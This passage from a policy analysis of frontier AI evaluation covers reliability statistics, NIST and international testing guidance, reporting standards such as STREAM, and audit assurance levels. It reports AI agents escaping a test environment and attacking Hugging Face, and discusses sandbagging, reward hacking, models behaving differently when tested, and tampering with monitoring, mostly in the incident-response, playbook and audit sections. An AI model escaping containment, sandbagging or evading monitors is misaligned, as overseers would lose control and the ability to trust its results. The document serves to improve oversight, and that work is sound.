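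The Princeton researchers found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. They call their findings preliminary, and the study used few benchmarks and no model from 2026. But their main point follows from arithmetic, so it does not depend on which models they tested.

Suppose that models P and Q both score 40%, retrieving 20 of the 50 files on average. P always breaks into the same 20 networks and always fails on the rest, while Q has a 40% chance of success at every attempt on every network. With ten attempts at each network, P still retrieves 20 files, but Q would retrieve almost all of them on average (50 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰) = 49.7).

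Q's inconsistency is a defect for a customer who wants dependable work, but Q is the more dangerous model when an attacker can retry unnoticed. Anyone writing a safety framework therefore needs the kind of data that the Princeton researchers want, but should not find a model's unreliability reassuring.

The researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement rather than an option. Their own study used five runs per task. They also wanted testers to vary the wording of instructions, compare a model's stated confidence with its results, and report the worst failures as well as the average. They pointed out that before an aviation system enters service, it must meet reliability targets that depend on the consequences of failure. They suggested that reliability thresholds could also inform decisions about deploying AI. Using thresholds this way would move NIST closer to a performance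 standard.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a little-known organisation called The Box Commons, observes that evaluations increasingly inform certification, legal compliance and insurance, and recommends that NIST address testing for certification. A certifier has to decide whether a model passes, whereas a researcher comparing two models can publish an uncertain result and leave readers to interpret it.

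### Two kinds of accuracy

The Princeton researchers focused on how results vary between attempts at the same task. NIST's next document, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), also covers how they vary between tasks. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider class of similar questions that the test represents. Testers often report the two as one number.

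Model P, for example, always succeeds on 20 networks and always fails on 30, so repeated attempts leave almost no doubt that its benchmark accuracy is 40%. But if the fifty networks are a random sample from a much larger class, the 95% interval for its generalized accuracy runs from about 26% to 54% (0.4 ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50)). More attempts at the same networks would not narrow this interval. The company would need about 200 networks to halve its width.

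P has exactly reached the company's threshold of twenty files (40%) if the threshold refers to accuracy on those fifty networks, but if it refers to accuracy on networks of that kind in general, the test doesn't show whether P is above or below it. A framework should therefore specify which accuracy its threshold refers to.

Testers can estimate both quantities from simple averages, as long as they calculate the uncertainty correctly for each. Keller and colleagues propose a further method, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which other fields already use but few AI evaluators do. A simple version for tasks that a model either passes or fails is

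log[p / (1 − p)] = a − d

where p is the probability that the AI model succeeds, a is its ability, and d is the difficulty of the task. The logarithm keeps p between 0 and 1, whatever the values of a and d. The method is "mixed" because it treats each AI model's ability as a fixed number to estimate, and the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero.

A model with an ability of 0 succeeds half the time on a task of average difficulty (d = 0) and about a quarter of the time on a harder task (d = 1.1). A statistical program estimates the abilities and difficulties together from all the results, then calculates the generalized accuracy by averaging p over the whole bell curve, including tasks that nobody has written.

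Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, the GLMMs gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A tester could say which model in such a pair did better on the benchmark, but not which would do better on new questions of the same kind.

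The method can also reveal problems within a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the question-writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Different things may be hard for the writers and the models, or some labels may be wrong. An unexpectedly hard question might have a faulty answer key, like some programming tasks OpenAI's engineers found.

Two models or two tasks with the same score can differ in the way that P and Q do. On BIG-Bench Hard, the models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. NIST found that, compared with the logic questions, results on the table questions varied less between attempts at the same question and more from question to question.

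The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how question difficulty is distributed. NIST acknowledges this and notes that testers can check some of these assumptions against the data. Testers cannot use the same data to check whether the practice networks resemble real ones. Generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test, so if every practice network lacks defenders, even a perfect estimate applies only to undefended networks.

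### Advice for outside evaluators

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It completed its first guidance document at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document builds on AI 800-2 but is for third-party evaluators who use tests they did not write.

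*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is most specific about elicitation. It recommends that evaluators try out prompts and settings on different tasks from those used for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests a handful of tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Evaluators should not look at the final test tasks while tuning, because they might find a prompt that happens to suit those tasks and overestimate what the model can do elsewhere.

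With fifty practice networks, an evaluator might use 3 for exploration, 35 for tuning and 12 for the final test. If the model then retrieved 5 of the 12 files, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 19% to 68%, which is far too wide to show whether the rate is above a 40% threshold. Reserving practice networks for elicitation is good practice, but it makes a small test less precise. The international network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of tuning tasks usually matters more than their share of the total, so a developer could avoid much of the problem by building more practice networks.

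Other parts of the document address the causes of unreliable scores. Evaluators should run several trials per task, keep complete logs, and record the settings they rejected as well as those they used. If software or another AI model does the marking, they should compare a sample of its marks with human judgments. They should also check that the company serving the model has not supplied a weaker version, for example by comparing early results with published scores.

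The glossary describes preregistration as best practice. This means writing down, reviewing and approving the test plan before starting work on the model. A company that had preregistered its scoring rule could not choose, after seeing the results, how to count the files its model got by cheating. An outsider could check this by comparing the dated plan with the final report.

The document leaves the harder choices open. The network advises evaluators to look for cheating, isolate the test environment and turn off internet access unless the task needs it, but it gives no rule for scoring an attempt in which the model cheated. It also advises them to report when a model writes that it may be in a test, and to discuss how this affects the result. The network considers it an open question whether versions of a test that use less computing power are good practice at all.

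Nobody checks whether an evaluator follows the document, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. It could still matter in Europe, because the EU is a member of the network and the document refers to the three parts of rigour in the EU Code of Practice. If the AI Office argued that a developer's elicitation fell short of the state of the art, it could cite practices that ten governments' institutes had agreed on.

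### The tests it leaves out

The document covers only automated evaluations, mostly sets of questions that test a model's knowledge or reasoning. It excludes most of the tests that could determine whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

| Left out | Where safety frameworks depend on it |
|---|---|
| Building new evaluations | Writing tests for dangerous abilities that no public benchmark measures |
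| Interpreting results | Deciding whether a score means that the model has crossed a threshold |
| Testing safeguards | Showing that classifiers and refusals stop misuse once a model has crossed a threshold |
| Agent evaluations | Simulated cyberattacks and tests of automated AI research |
| Expert capability assessment | Judging whether a model can do specialists' work, for example in biology |
| Propensity evaluations | Looking for deception and sandbagging |
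| Human uplift studies | Measuring how much a model helps a novice with a biological task |

The document only partly covers the practice-network test, which is an agent evaluation because the model has to use tools and take many steps. It fully covers a set of multiple-choice questions on virology, but quick tests of this kind can no longer show whether the risk from Anthropic's models is low or high. The good practice that the ten members have agreed on therefore applies most fully to the tests that are least useful for judging that risk.

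Starting with automated tests makes sense because new evaluators will probably run them first, and they can screen many models cheaply. The network also says that many of its practices apply to agents, and it refers readers to other sources, including METR's protocol for agents and a RAND paper on uplift studies. Evaluators therefore have advice to follow for most of these tests, though not from a single agreed source.

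The lack of guidance on interpreting results matters more for safety frameworks. An evaluator could follow every recommendation and report an interval of 19% to 68% without telling the developer whether to add safeguards. In a companion paper that AISI summarises, France's institute, INESIA, recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. A developer that wrote this down before testing would have to say what it would do about an uncertain result.

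In another companion paper, Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole AI system rather than the model alone. The institute recommends realistic test environments and measures of both the result and how the system reached it. The network plans further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

NIST has started to address another of the gaps, how to measure uplift. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI asked for comments on a draft on the subject, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Guidance on sample sizes would be especially useful, since a trial as small as the earlier one with sixty volunteers can easily miss a dangerous effect.

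### Testing on withheld data

Evaluators who want others to check their work have to publish some of it, but a published test may end up in a later model's training data. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute's companion paper from ISED, Canada's innovation ministry, recommends openness by default. At a minimum, evaluators should disclose the test's purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold material that would help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards.

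Evaluators should also keep part of every test set private. A model that does much better on the published questions than on the private ones was probably trained on the published ones. ISED warns that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators may have to withhold a large proportion of the questions. It also cautions that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage companies to game them.

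In NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, which started in the summer of 2026, researchers supply datasets that nobody else can see and developers volunteer models for testing. NIST runs the tests itself and will publish each model's scores by name, with measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026). It uses the same data and scoring for every model, so a developer cannot choose a favourable version of either.

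This arrangement removes several of the problems with company-run tests, but so far it has not been used to test for dangerous abilities. The first three tests concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos. AITE started with results from a single model and, under its road map, is due to expand in four phases to hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas. NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new tasks or to treat a result as an endorsement.

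A separate benchmark, DualChem, comes closer to the risks in safety frameworks. CAISSI developed it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI. Its 600 chemistry questions could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and the developers keep the data private for the same reason as AITE. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

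That result raises doubts about the models' judgment, but it's hard to tell how much danger 67% represents. The reported figures don't show how many correct answers a novice would need to make a weapon, or how many they could find in a textbook. A developer could use DualChem to compare two models, but would need an uplift study to justify setting a threshold on it.

### When a model acts outside its test

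Testing can be dangerous if a model breaks out of the test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which contains ten voluntary practices for such cases. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

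| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff readiness | Give agents only the access they need; run drills |
| Detect | Monitoring; protection of the monitors | Keep agents away from the logs; plant decoys that reveal an escape |
| Respond | Evidence; shutdown | Save the model's weights and actions; pause similar agents |
| Recover | Checks before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
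| Report | Affected parties; government; the public | Tell the owner of any system that an agent entered |

The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's rules or security. A "near-miss" presents a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. An agent in the practice networks that found a way onto the internet but did not use it could be a near-miss, while using the route to attack another company would be an incident. An attack would not count if an outsider caused it by feeding the agent malicious instructions, because the agent would have been following instructions.

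This definition is broader than the one in the state laws, and the attack on Hugging Face would very probably meet it. But the state laws require developers to report the incidents they cover, while the agencies can only ask for voluntary reports beyond what the law already requires. "Significant" is also open to interpretation, and for now each organisation sets its own severity scores.

Many of the practices are more concrete than anything in AI 800-2. For example, an investigator could check whether an agent had access to its own logs, or whether a company had replayed an incident before restarting. The practices are probably more concrete because the agencies could draw on long experience of ordinary computer security, including NIST's guide to incident response. NIST plans to update that guide for AI and may add a part on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines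 AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

However, containment can conflict with good elicitation. The agencies recommend limiting an agent's network access to an approved list where possible, but a real attacker would have access to the whole internet. If a company cuts off too many tools, its model may score low because of those restrictions rather than because it is weak. The company would have to supply realistic substitutes inside the test environment or account for the missing tools when comparing the score with its threshold.

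The company decides whether to proceed. According to National Law Review's summary of the practices, the company should assess the risks before a training run or test and start only if its leaders find them acceptable. The document does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

The same article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, even though the agencies state that the practices are not legal guidance. Someone suing a developer whose agent had damaged their systems could point to each recommended control that the developer had left out. The developer might have a good reason for the omission, but it would have to explain it in court.

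## Rules for reporting an evaluation

NIST and the international network advise testers on how to run a test. Two other documents, both voluntary, list what a report on the test should disclose. Eight researchers proposed STREAM in August 2025, and OpenAI published the other document in May 2026. A company can meet STREAM even if the score is alarming or the test is badly designed, as long as the report gives readers enough detail to recognize the problem.

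### What STREAM requires

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and six colleagues (2025) proposed a "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Model reports are also called model cards or system cards. Most of the group worked at GovAI, METR, Stanford University or SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

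The first version covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. It gives some preliminary advice on uplift studies but does not grade them. McCaslin and colleagues thought the standard would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, but there appears to be no later version. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | Examples of what a report must disclose |
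|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which attacker and ability the test concerns; what score would be worrying |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of tasks; who wrote the answers; who or what marked them |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested; the safeguards in place; prompts, tools and token limits |
| Model performance | 3 | The score, its uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
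| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts did, or why there is no such comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion; what would have changed it; how long staff had to consider the results |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so a multiple-choice test with a human comparison has to meet only 20 criteria.

Each criterion has a minimum and a longer list for full credit. For uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a confidence interval. Full credit also requires the number of runs, and values that readers can find in the text, a table or a clearly labelled graph. A report earns one point on a criterion if it contains the whole minimum and all or most of the rest, half a point for the minimum alone, and no points otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns full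 marks on every criterion that applies.

The information must be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's designers published the experts' scores in a separate paper, the developer gets no credit unless it repeats them in the report. A developer can withhold dangerous details without losing marks if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government institute, and the report includes a statement from that party.

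STREAM grades only how an evaluation is reported. McCaslin and colleagues write that a report can meet the standard even if its tests or risk assessments are "highly flawed", as long as outsiders have enough information to discover the flaws. They warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

### Three reports, scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all helped to write the STREAM standard, applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers had published these reports before STREAM appeared, so they could not have written them to meet it.

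For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the minimum, and for eight of those, at least one earned full marks. No single test came close to meeting all 16. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long biology questions. The best-reported test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

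None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They included no sample questions, no full account of elicitation, and no specific result that would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that security and commercial secrecy may explain some of these gaps. The companies could easily have filled others, for instance by copying the number of questions from a benchmark's original paper.

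Two cases show how much a missing detail can matter. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. (For one test, the experts had taken a harder version.)

The other case concerns SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer, and reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, where the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the difference. OpenAI named the format in its o3 report but didn't explain how it might affect the result.

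These scores come from only three reports, and Reed and colleagues accept that others might grade them differently. Two of the three assessors usually graded each test separately, then all three settled disagreements by discussion or, occasionally, by vote. Their impression was that model reports had become more detailed over time. However, reporting on outside evaluators' tests may have declined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites analyses that found this, and notes that system cards often mention these evaluators without naming them or giving much detail about their methods.

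*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, covered about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. It checked whether each result came with basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as those for prompting the model and generating its answers. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the results. A score with a missing setting may still be correct, but it is hard to check. Most of these benchmarks have little to do with dangerous abilities.

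### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is a proposal for outside evaluators, whereas STREAM is mainly for developers' own reports. The playbook starts with the claim a test is meant to support, because a harness that suits one claim may be wrong for another.

| Claim | Suitable harness |
|---|---|
| Capability: the system can do this kind of task | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use |
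| Comparison: one system does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand |
| Safeguard: the protections withstand this kind of attack | A setup designed to produce the strongest credible attack by the relevant adversary, within a defined budget |

In the earlier example, an evaluator might give two models one attempt at each of the fifty practice networks. That would be a fair comparison, but the winner's score would not show how many files it could retrieve for an attacker who kept trying. OpenAI recommends describing a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the budget runs out, and supports this with results from AISI and METR like those described earlier.

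OpenAI also lists five threats to validity. Reward hacking and contamination (the model has seen the answers or can look them up) make a model look more capable than it is. Refusals, sandbagging, and "broken problems" (which nobody could solve fairly) make it look less capable.

Finally, it asks for six disclosures:

- the claim
- the content of the evaluation
- the system tested, including its harness and safeguards
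- the budget
- the elicitation methods
- the validity checks, and how any confirmed problems affected the score

The budget should include the expected cost per success, where applicable. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $10, a success costs $200 on average ($10 / 0.05). An attacker might be willing to pay that, even though a 5% success rate sounds reassuring.

OpenAI's own models are among those that evaluators would test under these rules. Its advice to use strong elicitation goes against its commercial interest, because strong elicitation makes a model look more dangerous. Other parts of its advice could work in its favour. Its example of a shared harness for comparing coding agents is its own software, Codex CLI, which may suit OpenAI's models best. It also warns, correctly, that testing safeguards with too large a budget can exaggerate a problem, but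 a developer could use this warning to dismiss an unwelcome result. Every disclosure is also subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns".

OpenAI has done at least some of this. METR lists a guide to setting up Codex among the materials it received for testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

A footnote in the playbook excludes tests of misalignment and of what models tend to do, because how the harness affects them needs more research. The playbook mentions sandbagging only as something that can spoil a capability test. STREAM's first version does not cover tests of misalignment or tendencies either, so neither document tells an evaluator how to report a test for deception.

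### From a bare score to a full report

Suppose a company called Cedar reports only that its new model "solved 40% of tasks" in a biology test. In each task, the model reads about a failed laboratory experiment and selects every likely cause from a list of ten. The table shows what Cedar could publish to follow both documents. All the details are invented.

| Item | What Cedar discloses | Source of the requirement |
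|---|---|---|
| Claim | The test estimates the model's capability under strong elicitation. | OpenAI |
| Threat | A novice might use the model to make a known virus. Troubleshooting is a major obstacle for novices, but the test cannot show whether they could carry out the advice. | STREAM |
| Meaning of the score | Before testing, Cedar decided that 50% or more would be strong evidence of a dangerous ability, and less would be evidence against it, because experts average 58%. | STREAM |
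| Sample task | "Cells die two days after thawing. Which steps could explain this?" Cedar prints the ten options, the answer key and the model's answer, and says that the task is of average difficulty. | STREAM |
| Tasks and marking | There are 200 equally weighted tasks, the whole test. Six Cedar biologists with PhDs wrote them, and two outside biologists checked the answers and removed 11 disputed tasks. An answer counts only if it is completely right. | Both |
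| System tested | Cedar tested the release version at its highest reasoning setting, with safety training and filters removed. It made no attempt to bypass safeguards, since none were active, and the model refused no tasks. | Both |
| Elicitation | Staff tried 12 prompts on separate tasks and print the best one. The model could search scientific papers and use a calculator, and its harness kept notes. Cedar gives the sampling settings and did no fine-tuning. | Both |
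| Budget | Each attempt could use 200,000 tokens, 50 steps and 20 minutes, with no retries. The average cost was $2 per attempt, or $5 per solved task. | Both |
| Result | The average over five runs was 40%, with a 95% interval of 33–47%. | STREAM |
| Other conditions | The model scored 31% without tools and 41% with twice the budget, its highest score in any condition. | STREAM |
| Human comparison | Fifteen biologists with PhDs, recruited through universities, each did 40 tasks and averaged 58% (95% interval 51–65%). They had the internet but no AI, took eight of the ten minutes allowed per task, and earned bonuses for right answers. | STREAM |
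| Validity checks | Software searched all 1,000 attempts and staff read 100. In four, the model had found the answer online, and Cedar counted these as failures. The model could not recite unseen tasks. It mentioned being tested in 3% of attempts and did no worse in them. | Mainly OpenAI |
| Conclusion | The model is weaker than experts at troubleshooting, so Cedar will release it with its existing safeguards. This test and a trial with novices counted most. | STREAM |
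| What would have changed it | A score of 50%, or a clear benefit in the novice trial, would have led to stronger safeguards. Cedar filed this rule with a government institute before testing. | STREAM |
| Forecast | Judging by earlier models, better tools may add five points within six months. The next model may reach 50%. | STREAM |
| Review | The safety team had nine working days before release. One of its six members thought the test too narrow, and the risk officer considered the objection. | STREAM |

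Readers could not tell from the 40% score alone whether they should worry. The full report shows that the model is 18 points behind the experts, that tools account for nine points of its score, and that more computing power barely helps. A critic could also use the report to argue that Cedar should strengthen its safeguards now. If better tools add the five points Cedar expects, the top of the interval would move from 47% to 52% within six months, passing the threshold.

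Following either document alone would not have produced this report. STREAM has no criterion for reward hacking or sandbagging. OpenAI's six items omit the human comparison, the statistical uncertainty and the result that would have changed the company's decision.

### A poor test, fully reported

A second invented company, Elm, also reports a score of 40%. Its test has only 20 tasks, and the model tries each one once, without tools and with its safety training active. It solves eight and refuses five. Elm then sets its threshold at 50%, gives its safety team one afternoon to consider the result, and releases the model.

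Elm could still earn full marks under STREAM, because it can meet many of the criteria by honestly reporting poor practice. It must disclose when it chose the threshold, but it can admit that it did so after seeing the score. It can answer "no" when stating, as required, whether it registered its interpretation in advance. It can say that a human comparison was too expensive, estimate the cost, and explain why it compared the model with an older one instead. It can also explain that it had no time to try other test conditions or ways around the refusals.

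Elm's result does not support its conclusion that the model is below 50%. The model solved eight of 20 tasks, and the 95% Wilson interval for that score is 22% to 61%. It refused five tasks and solved eight of the 15 it attempted, or 53%, so someone who bypassed the safety training might get a score above Elm's threshold.

OpenAI's playbook is harder to satisfy in this way, because it also gives advice on how to test. Elm's harness is far from the strongest credible setup, so the test cannot support a claim about what the model can do. Elm could avoid this by claiming only that the model scored 40% with this harness and budget. It could then supply all six disclosures, with a cursory reading of the 20 answers as its validity check. Elm's decision to release the model would rest on a claim the test did not support, but the playbook sets no penalty for that.

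### Disclosure as a first step

Disclosure can expose a test like Elm's before anyone has agreed what a good test is, which is the argument for starting with it. To take a real example, SecureBio states in its report on GPT-5.5 that it had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026. That is six weekdays, while the EU Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Six days may be enough for sets of questions, but publishing the dates lets readers ask whether it was.

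Reporting rules also go out of date more slowly than rules about method. A requirement to state the token budget still makes sense when budgets grow tenfold. Complying takes modest work, too: McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for every criterion and found that a few sentences were often enough. They point to the CONSORT guidelines in medicine, which specify what a report on a clinical trial must contain. Reports in a common format would give a future standards body much better evidence of which methods work.

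Evaluation reports may omit details that could help an attacker or a competitor, which limits what readers can check. Under STREAM, a third party's statement can replace the missing details, but readers then have to trust that party. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar choice for outside evaluators. A summary protects sensitive information but doesn't let readers assess the evidence, while a detailed report is more useful but takes more work and is more likely to expose vulnerabilities.

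Evaluators can at least tell readers whether the missing material matters. SecureBio promises to do so in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, and does not let developers redact results to hide unfavourable findings. Requiring this disclosure is sensible for any reporting standard, because readers who know that a gap affects a conclusion can give that conclusion less weight.

Disclosure rules also set no minimum standard for the test itself. STREAM sets a demanding standard for the report, which could make matters worse if people think a full score means the test was good. Elm's report would outscore all three that Reed and colleagues graded, although its test is worse than many of the tests in those reports. Somebody has to read the details and object, and the company can ignore the objection. Reuel and colleagues observe that incomplete reporting leaves interpretation to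 the people least able to do it. A complete report gives readers what they need to interpret the results, but doing so still takes expertise and time.

Neither document provides a way to check whether a report is true, which is the most serious limit. STREAM's graders read the report, not the test logs. They also can't grade a test that a developer never mentions, so a developer could leave out its most alarming result and still earn full marks on the others. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests as a reason for strong transparency norms, but a complete description of the official procedure would not have revealed that the cars behaved differently under test.

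Honest reports can also contain unreliable numbers. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it changed several scores after publishing them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI lowered its FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78%, then settled on 83%. It said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on details such as the version tested, but the first change to this score was almost ten points.

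Most evaluation results come from a single tester, so there is no second result to check them against. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks in their survey had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

A state that requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments could supply some of the missing standards, at least for biology, by adopting STREAM's criteria for what a summary must contain. Elm would then have to publish its five refusals, though it could still release the model. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk would already be a violation.

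## Proposed levels of audit and of evaluator access

An audit reduces how much readers must take an evaluation report on trust, because an outsider examines confidential evidence and compares what the company did with criteria. Financial auditors use accounting rules for this, but frontier AI has no accepted criteria with enough detail, as *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledged in January 2026. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, once led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that works on AI audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

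Researchers and companies have also proposed how closely an auditor should look, what an evaluator should be able to see, and who should pay and supervise the auditors.

### What an auditor can compare a company with

Brundage and colleagues give auditors two tasks. One is to verify a company's claims, which requires no outside standard. If Alder, the strict company in the earlier example, claims to make ten attempts at each practice network, an auditor can check this in the logs.

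The other task is to evaluate the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. These could come from regulations, international standards, industry practice and the company's own policy, with experts filling the gaps. But existing regulations contain few substantive standards, and a vague policy like that of Birch, the other invented company, gives an auditor little to check.

Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors choose their own metrics and criteria for success. Birch's auditor could then object to releasing a model that retrieved 31 files. Another auditor might use a more lenient criterion and approve the same release, so a common minimum is still needed. Their paper mentions proposals for governments to set a maximum level of risk and for private bodies to find efficient ways of staying below it, but does not recommend a specific path.

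### Four levels of assurance

To specify how thorough an audit should be, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. An audit can reach a high level and still conclude that the company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | What the auditor sees | Time and rough cost | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
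|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computer use and past incidents; staff in several departments | At least several months; $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs |
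| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and safety decisions, with authority to examine anything | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

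Audits at the first two levels can detect mistakes and carelessness, but not a determined attempt to deceive. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out significant deception, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying compliance with an arms-control treaty.

Higher audit levels also cover more of the company. Suppose an auditor confirms that a company's public model retrieves eight files from the practice networks. The company's engineers use an internal version with more tools, which retrieves thirty. The auditor's finding is correct but misleading about the company's risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. It can also happen when a company changes a filter after the audit, or protects its product well but leaves the model's weights easy to steal.

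Under the proposal, each audit would state the conditions on which its conclusions depend, such as the model version and its safeguards. The audit's status would drop automatically after a material change, so that outdated conclusions don't keep their standing. But nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material. The yearly audits that Illinois will require could become outdated well before the next one is due, since a developer may release several models in a year.

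When the paper appeared, AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice, and most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. The paper cites METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk as one of the first examples of AAL-1. It projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026, given some investment. Its dates for AAL-3 (early 2027) and AAL-4 (late 2027) were very uncertain guesses. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

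Cost is unlikely to stop a large developer from reaching AAL-2, since $1 million is a tiny share of its revenue. Skilled staff may be harder to find. The paper estimates that the specialised organisations and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI.

There is a good case against calling AAL-1 an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that such work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. It also describes an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud but auditors promise much less. A company that advertised its AAL-1 review as an "independent audit" could create the same misunderstanding. The paper proposes stating the level in the audit report, which would help readers who know what the levels mean.

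### What "appropriate" access could mean

An auditor's confidence depends largely on access. The EU Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access, but defines the word too generally to specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time.

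Access to the model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. A black-box evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers and sometimes its written reasoning. With grey-box access, the evaluator can see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token, and can fine-tune the model. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine and change all the internal calculations.

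Suppose a model starts to comply with a dangerous request once in a thousand attempts. A black-box evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it comply (0.999¹⁰⁰). A grey-box evaluator might notice after one query that the model gives a small probability to the first word of a helpful answer.

Information covers the training data, the deployed system's settings and tools, the company's own test results, and its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues build three access levels from these parts and match each level to a term the Code uses to define "appropriate".

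| Level | Access to the model | Main information | Time | Term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
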